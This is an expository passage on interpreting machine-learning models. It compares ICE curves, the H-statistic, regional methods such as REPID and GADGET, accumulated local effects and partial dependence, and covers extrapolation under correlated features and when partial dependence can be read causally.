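An ICE plot can show that x₂ interacts with another feature, but not that the other feature is x₃. The simplest way to look for it is to colour the curves by another feature. In the simulation, colouring by x₃ would completely separate the rising lines from the falling ones, while colouring by x₁ would leave the colours mixed. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves by the number of rooms and found that the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with more rooms than the median and to fall in the others. But the analyst has to guess which feature to use or try them one by one, which would take 37 plots in the depression trial. Interactions among several features may not be clear in any of these plots.

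The H-statistic gives each pair of features a number instead. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built it on the fact that the two-way partial dependence of two features that do not interact is the sum of their one-way curves. With all the functions shifted to average zero,

H²_jk = Σ [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / Σ PD_jk²,

where both sums run over the rows of the data and each function is evaluated at the row's own values of features j and k. H² is the share of the variation in the joint effect that the two separate curves miss. It is 0 without an interaction, and 1 if the whole effect is interaction, as for x₂ and x₃ in the simulation.

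For the house-price model with the bonus for big houses in good locations, the two-way values are 150, −50, 0 and −100 (in thousands of dollars, after subtracting the average), and the separate curves miss each by 25. This gives

H² = (4 × 25²) / (150² + 50² + 0² + 100²) = 2,500 / 35,000 ≈ 0.07,

the same 7% that the sum of the one-feature curves failed to reproduce earlier.

Friedman and Popescu define two more versions. One tests a single feature against all the others together, to see whether it interacts with any of them. The other tests whether three features interact jointly, beyond what their pairs explain. An analyst can therefore look first for features that interact, then for the features they interact with, then for triples. Friedman and Popescu tried this on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. The first version identified exactly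 the five features that interact. The second and third steps then showed that x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact as a triple, and that x₄ interacts only with x₅.

That result relied on a correction. A fitted model nearly always contains some accidental interactions, so H is rarely exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu estimate how large H would be by chance, using a procedure much like the lineup. They fit an additive model, scramble its residuals to make artificial outcomes, retrain the full model on those outcomes and compute H again. In the test they did this ten times and subtracted the average of these H values from the original.

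There is no agreed threshold for a large H, and H also depends on the features' separate effects, which contribute to its denominator. Suppose the bonus for big houses in good locations stays the same, but the separate effects of size and location shrink to 10,000 dollars in each direction. The sum in the denominator falls from 35,000 to 3,300, and H² rises from 0.07 to 0.76 with the interaction unchanged. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) proved this dependence in *REPID* and showed that it can distort a ranking of interactions. In one of their simulations, two pairs of features both had an H close to 1, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

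The same weakness may explain a result in Greenwell and colleagues, who fitted boosted trees to data from the standard test function with the sine term, with irrelevant features added. The H-statistic was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features and did not identify the one true interaction. Irrelevant features have almost no joint effect, so a little noise can account for most of it. Friedman and Popescu knew that H can be large for interactions that hardly matter, and they suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model's predictions instead when only influential interactions are of interest. This would not help in the house-price example, where size and location are the only features, but in a model with many features it ranks irrelevant pairs lower.

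### Grouping the curves into regions

H is a single number and does not show how the interaction changes the curve. ICE plots do, but they become unreadable with many rows, and a thousand lines merge into a solid band. The usual remedy is to plot a random sample of the curves, which can miss small groups. If 2% of the rows behave differently, a sample of 50 curves has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none of them.

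A middle way is to draw a few curves, each the average for a group of rows that respond alike, with a rule that defines each group. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters the ICE curves by slope, then looks for the one yes-or-no question about the other features that best separates each cluster from the rest. It merges clusters with nearly the same question. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the overall curve for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. *VINE* found a group, defined by whether it is a working day, in which rentals climb gently without the sharp peaks.

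Britton checked the questions against the H-statistic on three data sets. The feature in the question was among the three strongest partners by H in 60.5% to 65.7% of cases, compared with 23% to 30% for features picked at random. This is only a rough check, given the problems with H. The clustering also has to compare every pair of curves, which means about 151 million pairs for the 17,379 rows of the bike data.

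Herbinger and colleagues point out that the user has to choose the number of clusters, and that finding the groups first and the rules afterwards can produce rules that overlap or don't fit. Their method, REPID, grows a decision tree on the curves instead. It centres each ICE curve on its mean, then sums the squared distances over the grid between the curves in a group and the group's average curve. It tries every split on every other feature, keeps the one that reduces the total most, and repeats this within each resulting group. Because the curves are centred, the sum of squares depends only on interactions with the feature of interest, so each split removes as much interaction as possible.

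They tested it on a random forest trained on 500 rows from a function in which the slope of x₂ is

−8 + 8·1(x₁ > 0) + 16·1(x₃ = 0).

The four combinations of x₁ and x₃ give slopes of −8, 0, 8 and 16, so a split on x₃ should remove 80% of the variance between the curves and a further split on x₁ the other 20%. REPID split on x₃ first and removed 83.5%, then split both halves on x₁ and removed another 14%. Together, the four regional curves accounted for 97.5% of the differences between the ICE curves, and the tree identified both partner features in the right order.

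For a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic from the records of 891 passengers, the partial dependence on age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID split mainly on sex, passenger class and fare, and its regions accounted for 64% of the differences between the curves. The overall curve describes neither men in the middle and lower classes, whose predicted chance of survival drops steeply between childhood and the twenties, nor women in the upper and middle classes, whose predicted chance is high at every age.

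One drawback of REPID is that it builds a separate tree for each feature of interest, so the groups in the plot for age can differ from those in the plot for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extended REPID to GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that works for several features at once. GADGET can also use other kinds of effect curve, such as accumulated local effects, which average small changes in the prediction among rows with similar values. The paper tested it on a variant of the cancellation example, in which the slope of x₁ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of x₃. A neural network with ten hidden units explained 94% of the variance in new data, but its partial dependence on x₁ was nearly flat. GADGET needed one split, at x₃ ≈ 0, to remove almost all of the differences among the curves for each of the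 three features.

Users of either method still have to decide when to stop splitting. A deep tree leaves little interaction within each region but can produce dozens of plots. Decision trees can also change a lot when the data change a little, although the rankings of the partner features were stable when Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulations. If two possible partners are closely related, the tree may split on the one that isn't involved in the interaction.

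### Importance scores from the individual curves

Cancellation also affects Greenwell and colleagues' importance score, which averages the curves first and then takes the standard deviation of the result. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, reverse the order of the two steps. They compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve first and then average over the rows. They also report how much the standard deviations vary between rows. For Goldstein's function, with 10,000 curves, the results were:

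| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PD curve | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Variation of that standard deviation between rows | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

x₁ is the most important feature by a wide margin in the first row of the table and the least important in the second. The second row is correct. You can check the number for x₂ by hand, because a line with slope 5 or −5 over an even spread from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of 5/√3, or about 2.89.

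The ICE-based score can never be lower than the PD-based one, because averaging curves can cancel out variation but cannot create it. Palar and colleagues prove this for several classes of functions, including additive and multiplicative ones, but it holds in general. They suggest reading a gap between the two scores as a sign of interaction and equal scores as a sign of none.

The second half of this advice is unsafe, as their own proof for multiplicative models shows. If floor area is multiplied by a district price that is always positive, all the curves rise and nothing cancels, so the two scores are equal despite the interaction. The third row of the table would reveal the interaction, since the curves are steeper in expensive districts. But that row can also miss an interaction, as it does for x₂, where it is zero because the curves all vary by the same amount in opposite directions.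 All the curves have the same shape only when the two scores are equal and the variation between rows is zero.

The new score needs no model evaluations beyond the n × k already used for a partial dependence plot. Like the ICE plot, it does not identify the partner feature, and Palar and colleagues recommend using it with a measure of pairwise interactions. They assume that the inputs are independent, which is reasonable when an engineer chooses the designs to simulate but often wrong for data collected in the field.

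On more realistic problems, the two scores disagreed much less than on Goldstein's function. Palar and colleagues used 6,600 simulations of the drag on 510 aircraft wing profiles, 6,000 to train a model and 600 to test it. The model had eight features for the shape and one for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Both scores ranked the same four features highest, in the same order. They differed most on the features for the shape of the lower surface, one of which raised the predicted drag at positive angles of attack and lowered it at smaller ones. Either score would have identified the most important features, but an engineer who looked only at the partial dependence when choosing features to leave out of the next study might have dropped some of the lower-surface ones by mistake.

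## Correlated features and predictions far from the data

People often say that partial dependence and ICE plots assume independent features. Palar and colleagues assumed independence for their importance scores, and Grömping (2020) notes in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that critics have called partial dependence plots invalid for correlated features.

The definitions of partial dependence and ICE curves don't require the features to be independent. Partial dependence averages over a marginal distribution, which exists however strongly the features are related, and an ICE curve doesn't involve a distribution. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for every fitted linear model, the slope of a feature's curve is its coefficient, whatever the correlations. The earlier house-price example showed this for one model.

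Independence matters when someone reads the curve as a description of realistic cases. The curve's height at 120 square metres is the average prediction for houses of that size only if those houses have the same mix of other features as all houses, which is not the case in the town of 100 houses.

A more serious objection concerns the predictions themselves. It has three premises:

1. If two features are related, changing one and keeping the other creates rows unlike any in the data.
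2. Nobody has checked the model's predictions for such rows, because the training and test data contain none.
3. The average gives these predictions the same weight, 1/n, as all the others.

It follows that a partial dependence curve can depend heavily on predictions that nobody has a reason to trust.

Some of the rows describe impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch point out that varying pregnancy in a model that also includes sex requires predictions about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Grömping is more concerned about plausible rows that are missing from the data, since a flexible model has learned nothing about them either.

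The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Independent features don't produce unusual rows, at least when considered in pairs. A simple formula of the right form may also extrapolate well, which is why the linear model is safe.

### A V-shaped curve from a straight line

An exact example shows how bad the result can be. Let x₁ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let x₂ be almost equal to x₁ in every row, and suppose the fitted model is

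f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·1(|x₁ − x₂| > 0.5).

The prediction f is x₁, plus 10 if the two features differ by more than 0.5. They never differ that much in the data, so f equals x₁ on every real row, and no accuracy check on similar data can reveal the extra term.

To compute the partial dependence at v, the analyst sets x₁ to v in every row and leaves x₂ alone. If v is 0.2, the rows with x₂ above 0.7 get the extra 10, and they make up 30% of the data. In general the share is the distance between v and 0.5, so

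PD(v) = v + 10·|v − 0.5|.

Four rows are enough to reproduce this:

| x₁ set to | x₂ = 0.125 | x₂ = 0.375 | x₂ = 0.625 | x₂ = 0.875 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The curve falls from 5 to 0.5 and then rises to 6, although the prediction on the real rows rises steadily from 0 to 1. A reader would wrongly conclude that middle values of x₁ give the lowest predictions. Over a fine grid, a quarter of the model evaluations fall in a region with no data, where the model adds 10.

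The 10 is also arbitrary. No training row lies in that region, so a model with 0 or −10 there would be just as accurate, and with −10 the V would be upside down.

### Trained models do this too

Ordinary learning algorithms can also produce functions with misleading partial dependence plots. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) placed 200 points along the line x₂ = x₁, added noise to both coordinates (standard deviation 0.05), set the outcome to x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree's partial dependence on x₁ should have been a straight line, but it was much too high at x₁ ≈ 0.2. The average there included predictions from the corner with no data, where x₁ is small and x₂ is large, and those predictions were far too high.

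Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on each of 50 fresh data sets. Cross-validation, which tests a model on rows held out from training, gave an R² of 0.965 to 0.975. The best possible value was 0.972, so the models were excellent by this measure, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Hooker and Mentch explain why random forests and neural networks go wrong in different ways. They trained 100 random forests on data in which the outcome depended only on x₁, with a second feature x₂ correlated with it at 0.9. Near the data, the forests correctly ignored x₂. In the empty corners, each tree predicts the average outcome of training rows from elsewhere. Depending on the tree's splits, those rows may have a similar x₁ or a similar x₂, so the forest as a whole appears to use both features. Adding more trees doesn't remove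 this bias. The neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied a great deal from one training run to the next.

### Marking the observed values

ICE plots can expose extrapolation, provided that each curve has a dot at the row's own value. Goldstein and colleagues show this with simulated data in which the outcome is

Y = 10·x₁² + 1(x₂ ≥ 0) + noise.

The features x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, but no row has both above zero. The other three quadrants each contain a third of the data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 rows and drew the ICE curves for x₁, coloured by the sign of x₂. The curves for positive x₂ had dots, which mark the observed values, only where x₁ was negative. Where x₁ was positive, they rose roughly like x₁², although the training data had no rows there.

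Here the rise agrees with the formula when the formula is extended to the empty quadrant. The data could not have confirmed this, and another algorithm might have continued the curves differently. Without the dots, the two groups of curves would have looked equally well supported.

The same check changed the interpretation of two plots of real data. In the white wine model, the falling curves for low-alcohol wines turned upwards at higher pH, but the data contained no low-alcohol wines at those pH values. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the network had carried over the upward trend from higher-alcohol wines. In a random forest that predicted diabetes for 332 Pima Indians, the steepest increases in predicted risk with skin thickness were mostly for younger people, and these were also extrapolations.

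The dots alone don't show where a curve leaves the data. A curve can be far from its own dot and still be in a region with plenty of data, because other rows are nearby. Whether a region has data depends on all the complement features together, and a plot can show only one or two of them by colour. In the simulation, the empty region was visible because Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by x₂.

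Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the row's other features. This requires an estimate of the conditional distribution, which they had because they simulated the data. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, since the average could attribute the effect of x₂ to x₁.

### Averaging over similar rows

That tempting average has a name. An M-plot, short for marginal plot, shows the average prediction among the rows whose feature of interest is close to v:

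M(v) = E[f(X_S, X_C) | X_S = v].

Despite its name, the marginal plot (M-plot) uses the conditional distribution of the complement features. It needs no artificial rows, so it involves no extrapolation. In the V-shaped example, it correctly gives M(v) = v.

Friedman considered this average in 2001 and rejected it. His reason was that it reflects the model's dependence on the chosen feature and also whatever comes along with that feature in the data. Take the house formula from the beginning, 40,000 + 2,000 × area − 1,000 × age, and suppose that new houses in the town are 5 years old and old ones 65. The large houses are then 25 years old on average and the small ones 50:

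| | Average age | M-plot | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 m²) | 50 | 110,000 | 125,000 |
| Large (120 m²) | 25 | 255,000 | 245,000 |
| Difference | | 145,000 | 120,000 |

Sixty extra square metres add 120,000 dollars in this model. The M-plot shows 145,000 because the larger houses are also 25 years newer, which adds another 25,000. This is called omitted variable bias. An M-plot can even show an effect for a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. In Apley's tree example, the M-plots for x₁ and x₂ were almost the same curve, although one true effect is linear and the other quadratic.

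### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative keeps the realistic rows of the M-plot and removes its bias. The idea is to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve takes five steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature of interest into K intervals, usually at quantiles, so that each contains about n/K rows.
2. For each row, compute two predictions, one with the feature at the upper edge of the row's own interval and one with it at the lower edge. Keep the complement features as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
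3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The running total is the height of the curve at each interval's upper edge.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the data.

If D_q is the average difference in interval q, which has edges z_{q−1} and z_q and contains n_q rows, then

D_q = (1/n_q) × Σ [f(z_q, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(z_{q−1}, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)],

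ALE(z_q) = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_q − constant,

where the sum in D_q runs over the rows i in that interval.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the bias. A house's age is the same in both predictions, so its effect cancels, and each difference in the house formula is 2,000 dollars times the width of the interval. The rows also stay realistic, because each one moves only to the edges of its own interval.

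In the V-shaped example with four intervals of width 0.25, each of the four rows stays within 0.25 of its true x₁. The extra 10 never appears, every difference is 0.25, and the running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This took eight evaluations, against 20 for the table above. All three methods can also produce a curve for x₂, which has no effect on the prediction in any real row:

| | Curve for x₁ at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Curve for x₂ at 0, 0.5 and 1 |
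|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 5, 0.5, 6 | 5.5, 0.5, 5.5 |
| M-plot | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| ALE, before the final shift | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only ALE has both curves right as descriptions of f on the data.

As the intervals shrink, the curve approaches

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_S | X_S = z] dz − constant,

with the integral running from the feature's minimum up to v. At each value z, ALE averages the model's slope over the rows that are really near z, then accumulates these averages. (For a neural network the gradient can supply the slopes, which saves further evaluations.) The slope of a partial dependence curve is the same average taken over all rows. The two can therefore differ only if the model's slope depends on the complement features *and* the complement features are related to the feature of interest. In an additive model the curves agree at any correlation, and with independent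 features they agree whatever the interactions.

The V-shaped model has such an interaction, but only in the region without data. Comparing a partial dependence curve with an ALE curve is also a quick test. If their shapes clearly differ, the model has an interaction and the features are dependent, and it is worth checking whether the interaction lies where the data are.

### What ALE costs

An ALE curve for one feature needs two model evaluations per row, or 2n for n rows, however many intervals it has. Partial dependence needs k × n for k grid points, so with 50 grid points it needs 25 times as many. For a pair of features, ALE needs four evaluations per row and partial dependence needs k², so with 50 grid points per feature partial dependence needs 625 times as many. In the time-use study, ALE would have cut the evaluations per activity from 603,590 to 18,572.

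Apley timed ALE and partial dependence on census data for 30,162 people, using a boosted model of 6,000 trees that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. An ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds on a laptop, and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid points took about 9 minutes. For the joint plot of age and weekly working hours, ALE took 15 seconds with 50 intervals per feature, and partial dependence took 35 minutes with 20 grid points per feature.

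These ratios assume that both methods use every row. An analyst could estimate partial dependence from 300 random rows at 100 grid points with 30,000 evaluations, about half of what ALE needs for all 30,162 people. ALE can use a sample too, but it divides the rows among the intervals, so 300 rows in 100 intervals would leave three in each.

The census plots were also nearly identical under the two methods. Age, education and working hours are surely related to one another and to the other features, but the extrapolation did not visibly distort the plots. Correlation is a reason to check a partial dependence plot, but it doesn't prove the plot wrong.

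### Where ALE fails

ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't abolish it, since it still moves rows to the edges of their intervals. When two features are almost identical, even a short move can leave the data. Suppose x₂ is always within 0.01 of x₁, and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·1(x₁ − x₂ > 0.03).

Again f equals x₁ on all real rows. With 20 intervals of width 0.05, moving the rows to the upper edge of their interval puts 40% of them in the region with the extra 10, and moving them to the lower edge puts none there. The average difference is therefore 0.05 + 4 = 4.05 in every interval. ALE sums these differences, so its curve rises by 81 over the full range instead of 1. The partial dependence curve rises by about 11, which is also wrong but much closer. With 100 intervals, no row moves far enough to reach the region, so ALE is correct.

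The example is contrived, but choosing intervals is difficult in practice. Wide intervals bring back extrapolation and smooth over local detail. Narrow ones contain few rows, which makes each average noisy, and an error in one interval changes the height of the curve everywhere to the right of that interval. An analyst can redraw the curve with several values of K, and each curve takes the same amount of computation. In a two-way ALE plot, some cells may be empty, and Apley marks them in black.

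No choice of intervals helps when two features are indistinguishable in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, the models x₁, 2x₁ − x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ make the same predictions on the data. ALE and partial dependence both give x₁ a slope of 1, 2 or 5, depending on which model training produced. Each slope is correct for its model but isn't a finding about the data.

Interactions cause a different problem, which Grömping works out for the model

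f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂,

where x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Every ICE curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1·x₁. The partial dependence is 210 + 0.5·x₂ at any correlation. The ALE curve changes with the correlation, up to a constant:

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | ALE curve for x₂ | Slope at x₂ = 40 | Slope at x₂ = 60 |
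|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.3·x₂ − 0.018·x₂² | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5·x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −1.3·x₂ + 0.018·x₂² | 0.14 | 0.86 |

All three rows of the table use the same model. At a correlation of 0.9, data rows with x₂ near 40 have an average x₁ of 6.4, which gives a slope of 0.14, and those with x₂ near 60 have an average x₁ of 13.6, which gives a slope of 0.86. ALE joins these local slopes into a bent curve that no individual data row follows, so the curve's shape doesn't show how a typical case would respond to a change in x₂ from 40 to 60.

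Apley discusses a simpler case, f = x₁·x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere. The average slope near x₁ is ρ·x₁, so ALE gives the parabola ρ·(x₁² − 1)/2. (The 2016 paper prints it without the division by 2.) He sees a case for the parabola when ρ is large, because the slope then mostly has the same sign as x₁. But he calls the debate between the two curves largely academic, since nobody should interpret one-feature curves alone when the interaction is this strong.

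Grömping proposes a stratified partial dependence plot for interactions between correlated features. The analyst divides the rows into groups by the second feature and draws a separate curve for each group, similar to REPID's regional curves. The second feature varies less within a group, so the averages also include fewer rows with unrealistic feature combinations.

### Evidence from importance scores

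Most recent work on this problem concerns importance scores rather than plots, but the extrapolation is the same. A common score measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's column is shuffled, which pairs each value with the other features from a different row. Hooker and Mentch tested this score on 2,000 rows in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. When all the features were independent, the score ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the score for forests and networks ranked these two above three other features with the same weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear models was still correct.

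Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, compared ALE importance scores with scores from shuffling and from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging over many partly artificial rows. They trained 100 neural networks on the same 200 points along a line, where the true function depends about equally on the two features. All the methods were about right on average, but relative to their size, the shuffling and Shapley scores varied two to four times as much between networks as the ALE scores. In the worst network, the Shapley scores were 0.689 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂, so an analyst with only that network would have discarded x₂. The worst pair of ALE scores was 0.202 and 0.379.

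More data reduced the variation but left a bias. With 10,000 rows, a neural network, a boosted model and a random forest all reached an R² of about 0.97. In the true function, x₁ and x₂ are equally important and x₃, which is strongly correlated with x₂, matters less. Shuffling gave this order for the neural network, but for the forest it ranked x₃ (2.01) above x₂ (1.87). An ALE-based score that includes interactions gave x₃ 1.24 and x₂ 1.65 for the forest. On real data, for a network that predicted bike hire from 17,333 hourly records, shuffling and the ALE-based scores agreed on the two most important features and differed only slightly on the next two.

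Borgonovo and colleagues found the most extreme case in the Boston housing data. A linear regression with pairwise interaction terms was the most accurate of their three models on test data, with an R² of 0.92. Shuffling the feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, increased the model's squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. When they changed ZN only in ways compatible with the other features, the increase was 0.72. For one house worth 8,800 dollars, the Shapley calculation included a prediction of about minus one million dollars. The random forest was much less affected, probably because it can only average prices in its training data. A simple formula is reliable far from the data if it has the right form, as in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, but products of features can grow without limit.

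Borgonovo and colleagues also tested two scores based on ALE and concluded that one of them still suffers from extrapolation. That result should be interpreted cautiously because the score adds up squared differences across intervals and so shrinks as the grid becomes finer. For a feature with a coefficient of 1 on the range from 0 to 1, the score is 0.005 with ten equal intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred.

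Borgonovo and colleagues also disagree with Zhu and Apley about how important a correlated feature is. In the ten-feature test, x₁ and x₃ both have a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues put the true importance of x₁ at 0.033 when it is strongly correlated with x₂, against 0.176 for x₃, because x₂ already contains most of the information in x₁. Zhu and Apley think x₁ and x₃ should be equally important, because a change of one unit in either changes the prediction by the same amount. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the information x₁ adds to the data but doesn't change how the model uses x₁.

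### Describing the model or describing the data

The best defence of partial dependence rests on the same distinction. The plots describe f, and f does return an extra 10 when x₁ and x₂ are far apart. On this view, the V is correct and ALE's straight line hides a serious flaw.

This reply is convincing when the model may have to handle such inputs. A company that plans to use the V-shaped model in a new region, where x₁ and x₂ might not move together, needs to know about the jump before it goes live. An engineer who can set a machine's inputs independently also needs to know how the model behaves at combinations past operators didn't choose. Zhu and Apley similarly point out, in discussing importance, that correlations in the training data may disappear once someone controls the features separately. Seeing how a model behaves at unusual inputs also helps people find its mistakes.

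Even for these purposes, the average works poorly. The V doesn't show that the predictions are fine when x₁ and x₂ are similar and wrong elsewhere, and a reader could easily mistake it for a smooth effect of x₁. The ICE curves show the jumps of exactly 10, and the dots show that these jumps occur away from the data. Changing one feature at a time also reaches only some of the unusual inputs, so a plot that shows no problems doesn't mean that the model behaves well away from the data.

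The defence doesn't work for someone who wants to know how predictions vary among the patients or houses the model will see, if these resemble the training data. The extra 10 will then never occur, and a curve that includes it gives the wrong shape. The defence is even weaker for someone who wants to learn about the world, since the data contain no evidence about what happens in the empty region. ALE doesn't settle how the world works either, because unmeasured causes can distort any curve drawn from observational data. For both readers, ALE is the better default, together with a scatter plot of the feature of interest against its closest correlates.

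Auditors have reason to check both kinds of curve and the individual predictions, because people can deliberately build models whose plots mislead.

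## When a curve can be read as cause and effect

A partial dependence curve can describe the model correctly, without any extrapolation, and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the feature. Under certain conditions, though, it does answer that question. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, pointed out that Friedman's formula is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

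E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] p(x_C) dx_C.

Y is the outcome, and do(X_S = x_S) means that somebody sets the feature to x_S, rather than selecting cases that already have that value. The right-hand side is a weighted average over groups of cases with identical complement features. Each group contributes the average outcome among its cases whose feature equals x_S, weighted by the group's share of the whole population. A model f trained to predict Y estimates the average inside the integral, and replacing that average with f gives the partial dependence formula.

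Take 100 invented maize fields, where farmers mostly fertilize the better soil:

| | Fertilized fields | Their average yield | Unfertilized fields | Their average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich soil | 40 | 5 tonnes | 10 | 4 tonnes |
| Poor soil | 10 | 3 tonnes | 40 | 2 tonnes |

Fertilizer adds one tonne on either soil. A plain comparison gives 4.6 tonnes for fertilized fields and 2.4 for the others. The difference of 2.2 is too large because most of the fertilized fields have rich soil. The adjustment formula weights each soil by its 50% share in both averages, which gives 4 and 3 tonnes and the correct difference of 1. A model that had learned this table would have the same partial dependence.

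### Three premises and how they fail

Pearl's formula relies on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A back-door path is a chain of arrows that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing *into* the feature. Here it runs from fertilizer back to soil and from soil on to yield. A partial dependence curve shows a causal effect if

1. the model is close to the true average outcome for each combination of features,
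2. the complement features block every back-door path, and
3. no complement feature lies downstream of the feature of interest, meaning that the feature of interest does not cause any of them.

The data must also include fertilized and unfertilized fields on each soil, since otherwise the model has to extrapolate. Breaking any one of the premises changes the answer for the maize fields:

| Model | Rise in the curve from fertilizer |
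|---|---|
| Correct model with fertilizer and soil | 1 tonne |
| Decision tree with a single question | 0 |
| Best model without soil | 2.2 tonnes |
| Best model with soil and a midsummer leaf measurement | 0.2 tonnes |

The single-question tree fails the first premise. It splits on soil, which separates the yields best, and never uses fertilizer. Yet it explains 91% of the variance in the table, so a model can be accurate overall and still get the effect of one feature wrong.

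The model without soil omits a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Its predictions of 4.6 and 2.4 tonnes are the best possible from fertilizer alone, so more data or a better algorithm would not help. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing observational estimates with an experiment. The model of the outcome that a new product feature mainly targeted scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5, and a missing confounder was a plausible reason. Usually there is no such warning. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models with strong test results gave a large weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target, and they did badly on what-if questions.

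Adding every available feature can also bias the curve. Suppose an irrigation scheme favoured fields near the river and fields with wealthy owners, and wealthy owners also buy more fertilizer. Among the irrigated fields, those with poorer owners are mostly near the river, where yields are higher anyway. Comparing irrigated fields with each other therefore makes fertilizer look less useful than it is. But irrigation may affect both fertilizer use and yield, so leaving it out could bias the curve too. Zhao and Hastie draw a diagram with this structure. The solution is to include irrigation along with either wealth or distance to the river.

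When the outcome causes the feature, a partial dependence curve cannot be read as cause and effect, whatever the complement features are. Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* gives the example of a model that predicts temperature from ice-cream consumption. The curve rises with consumption, but eating more ice cream does not warm the weather.

### Features downstream of the feature of interest

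The example in the last row of the table violates the third premise. Suppose fertilizer raises a leaf index from 2 to 4 on average, with some variation between fields, and that yield is a constant for the soil, plus 0.2 for fertilizer, plus 0.4 times the leaf index. The full effect of fertilizer is 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1 tonne. The leaf index is a mediator, a feature through which fertilizer acts on yield. Partial dependence changes fertilizer but not the leaf index, so it shows only the direct effect of 0.2 tonnes. Without the leaf index in the model, the plot would show the full tonne, but the model's predictions would be worse. People who choose features only for accuracy will therefore tend to keep mediators.

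Dassen tested this with random forests on simulated data, where the true effect of an intervention is known. When the second feature was a confounder and the model included it, the partial dependence curves were close to the true effect except at the extremes. When the second feature was a mediator, the curves were too flat in all nine combinations of sample size and noise, and the error grew with sample size.

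Zhao and Hastie found a mediator problem in the Boston housing data. Homes further from the main employment centres cost more in the raw data, but a random forest's ICE plot shows prices falling with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay to live near work if everything else is equal, but that central districts have drawbacks such as more crime. Someone who read the ICE plot as the full effect of location would get its direction wrong.

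Zhao and Hastie argue that the premises are plausible for air pollution in the same data, since pollution is unlikely to cause the other features, such as the number of rooms. In the partial dependence curves from three algorithms, the predicted price changes little until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where it drops. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or a remaining confounder causes the drop.

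### ICE curves and one person's outcome

If the three premises hold, an ICE curve shows the average outcome for people with the same recorded features as the patient. It is easy to mistake this for what would happen to that particular patient. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* defines the effect on one person as Y₁ − Y₀, the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. (The paper also abbreviates this as ICE, for individual causal effect.) Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't.

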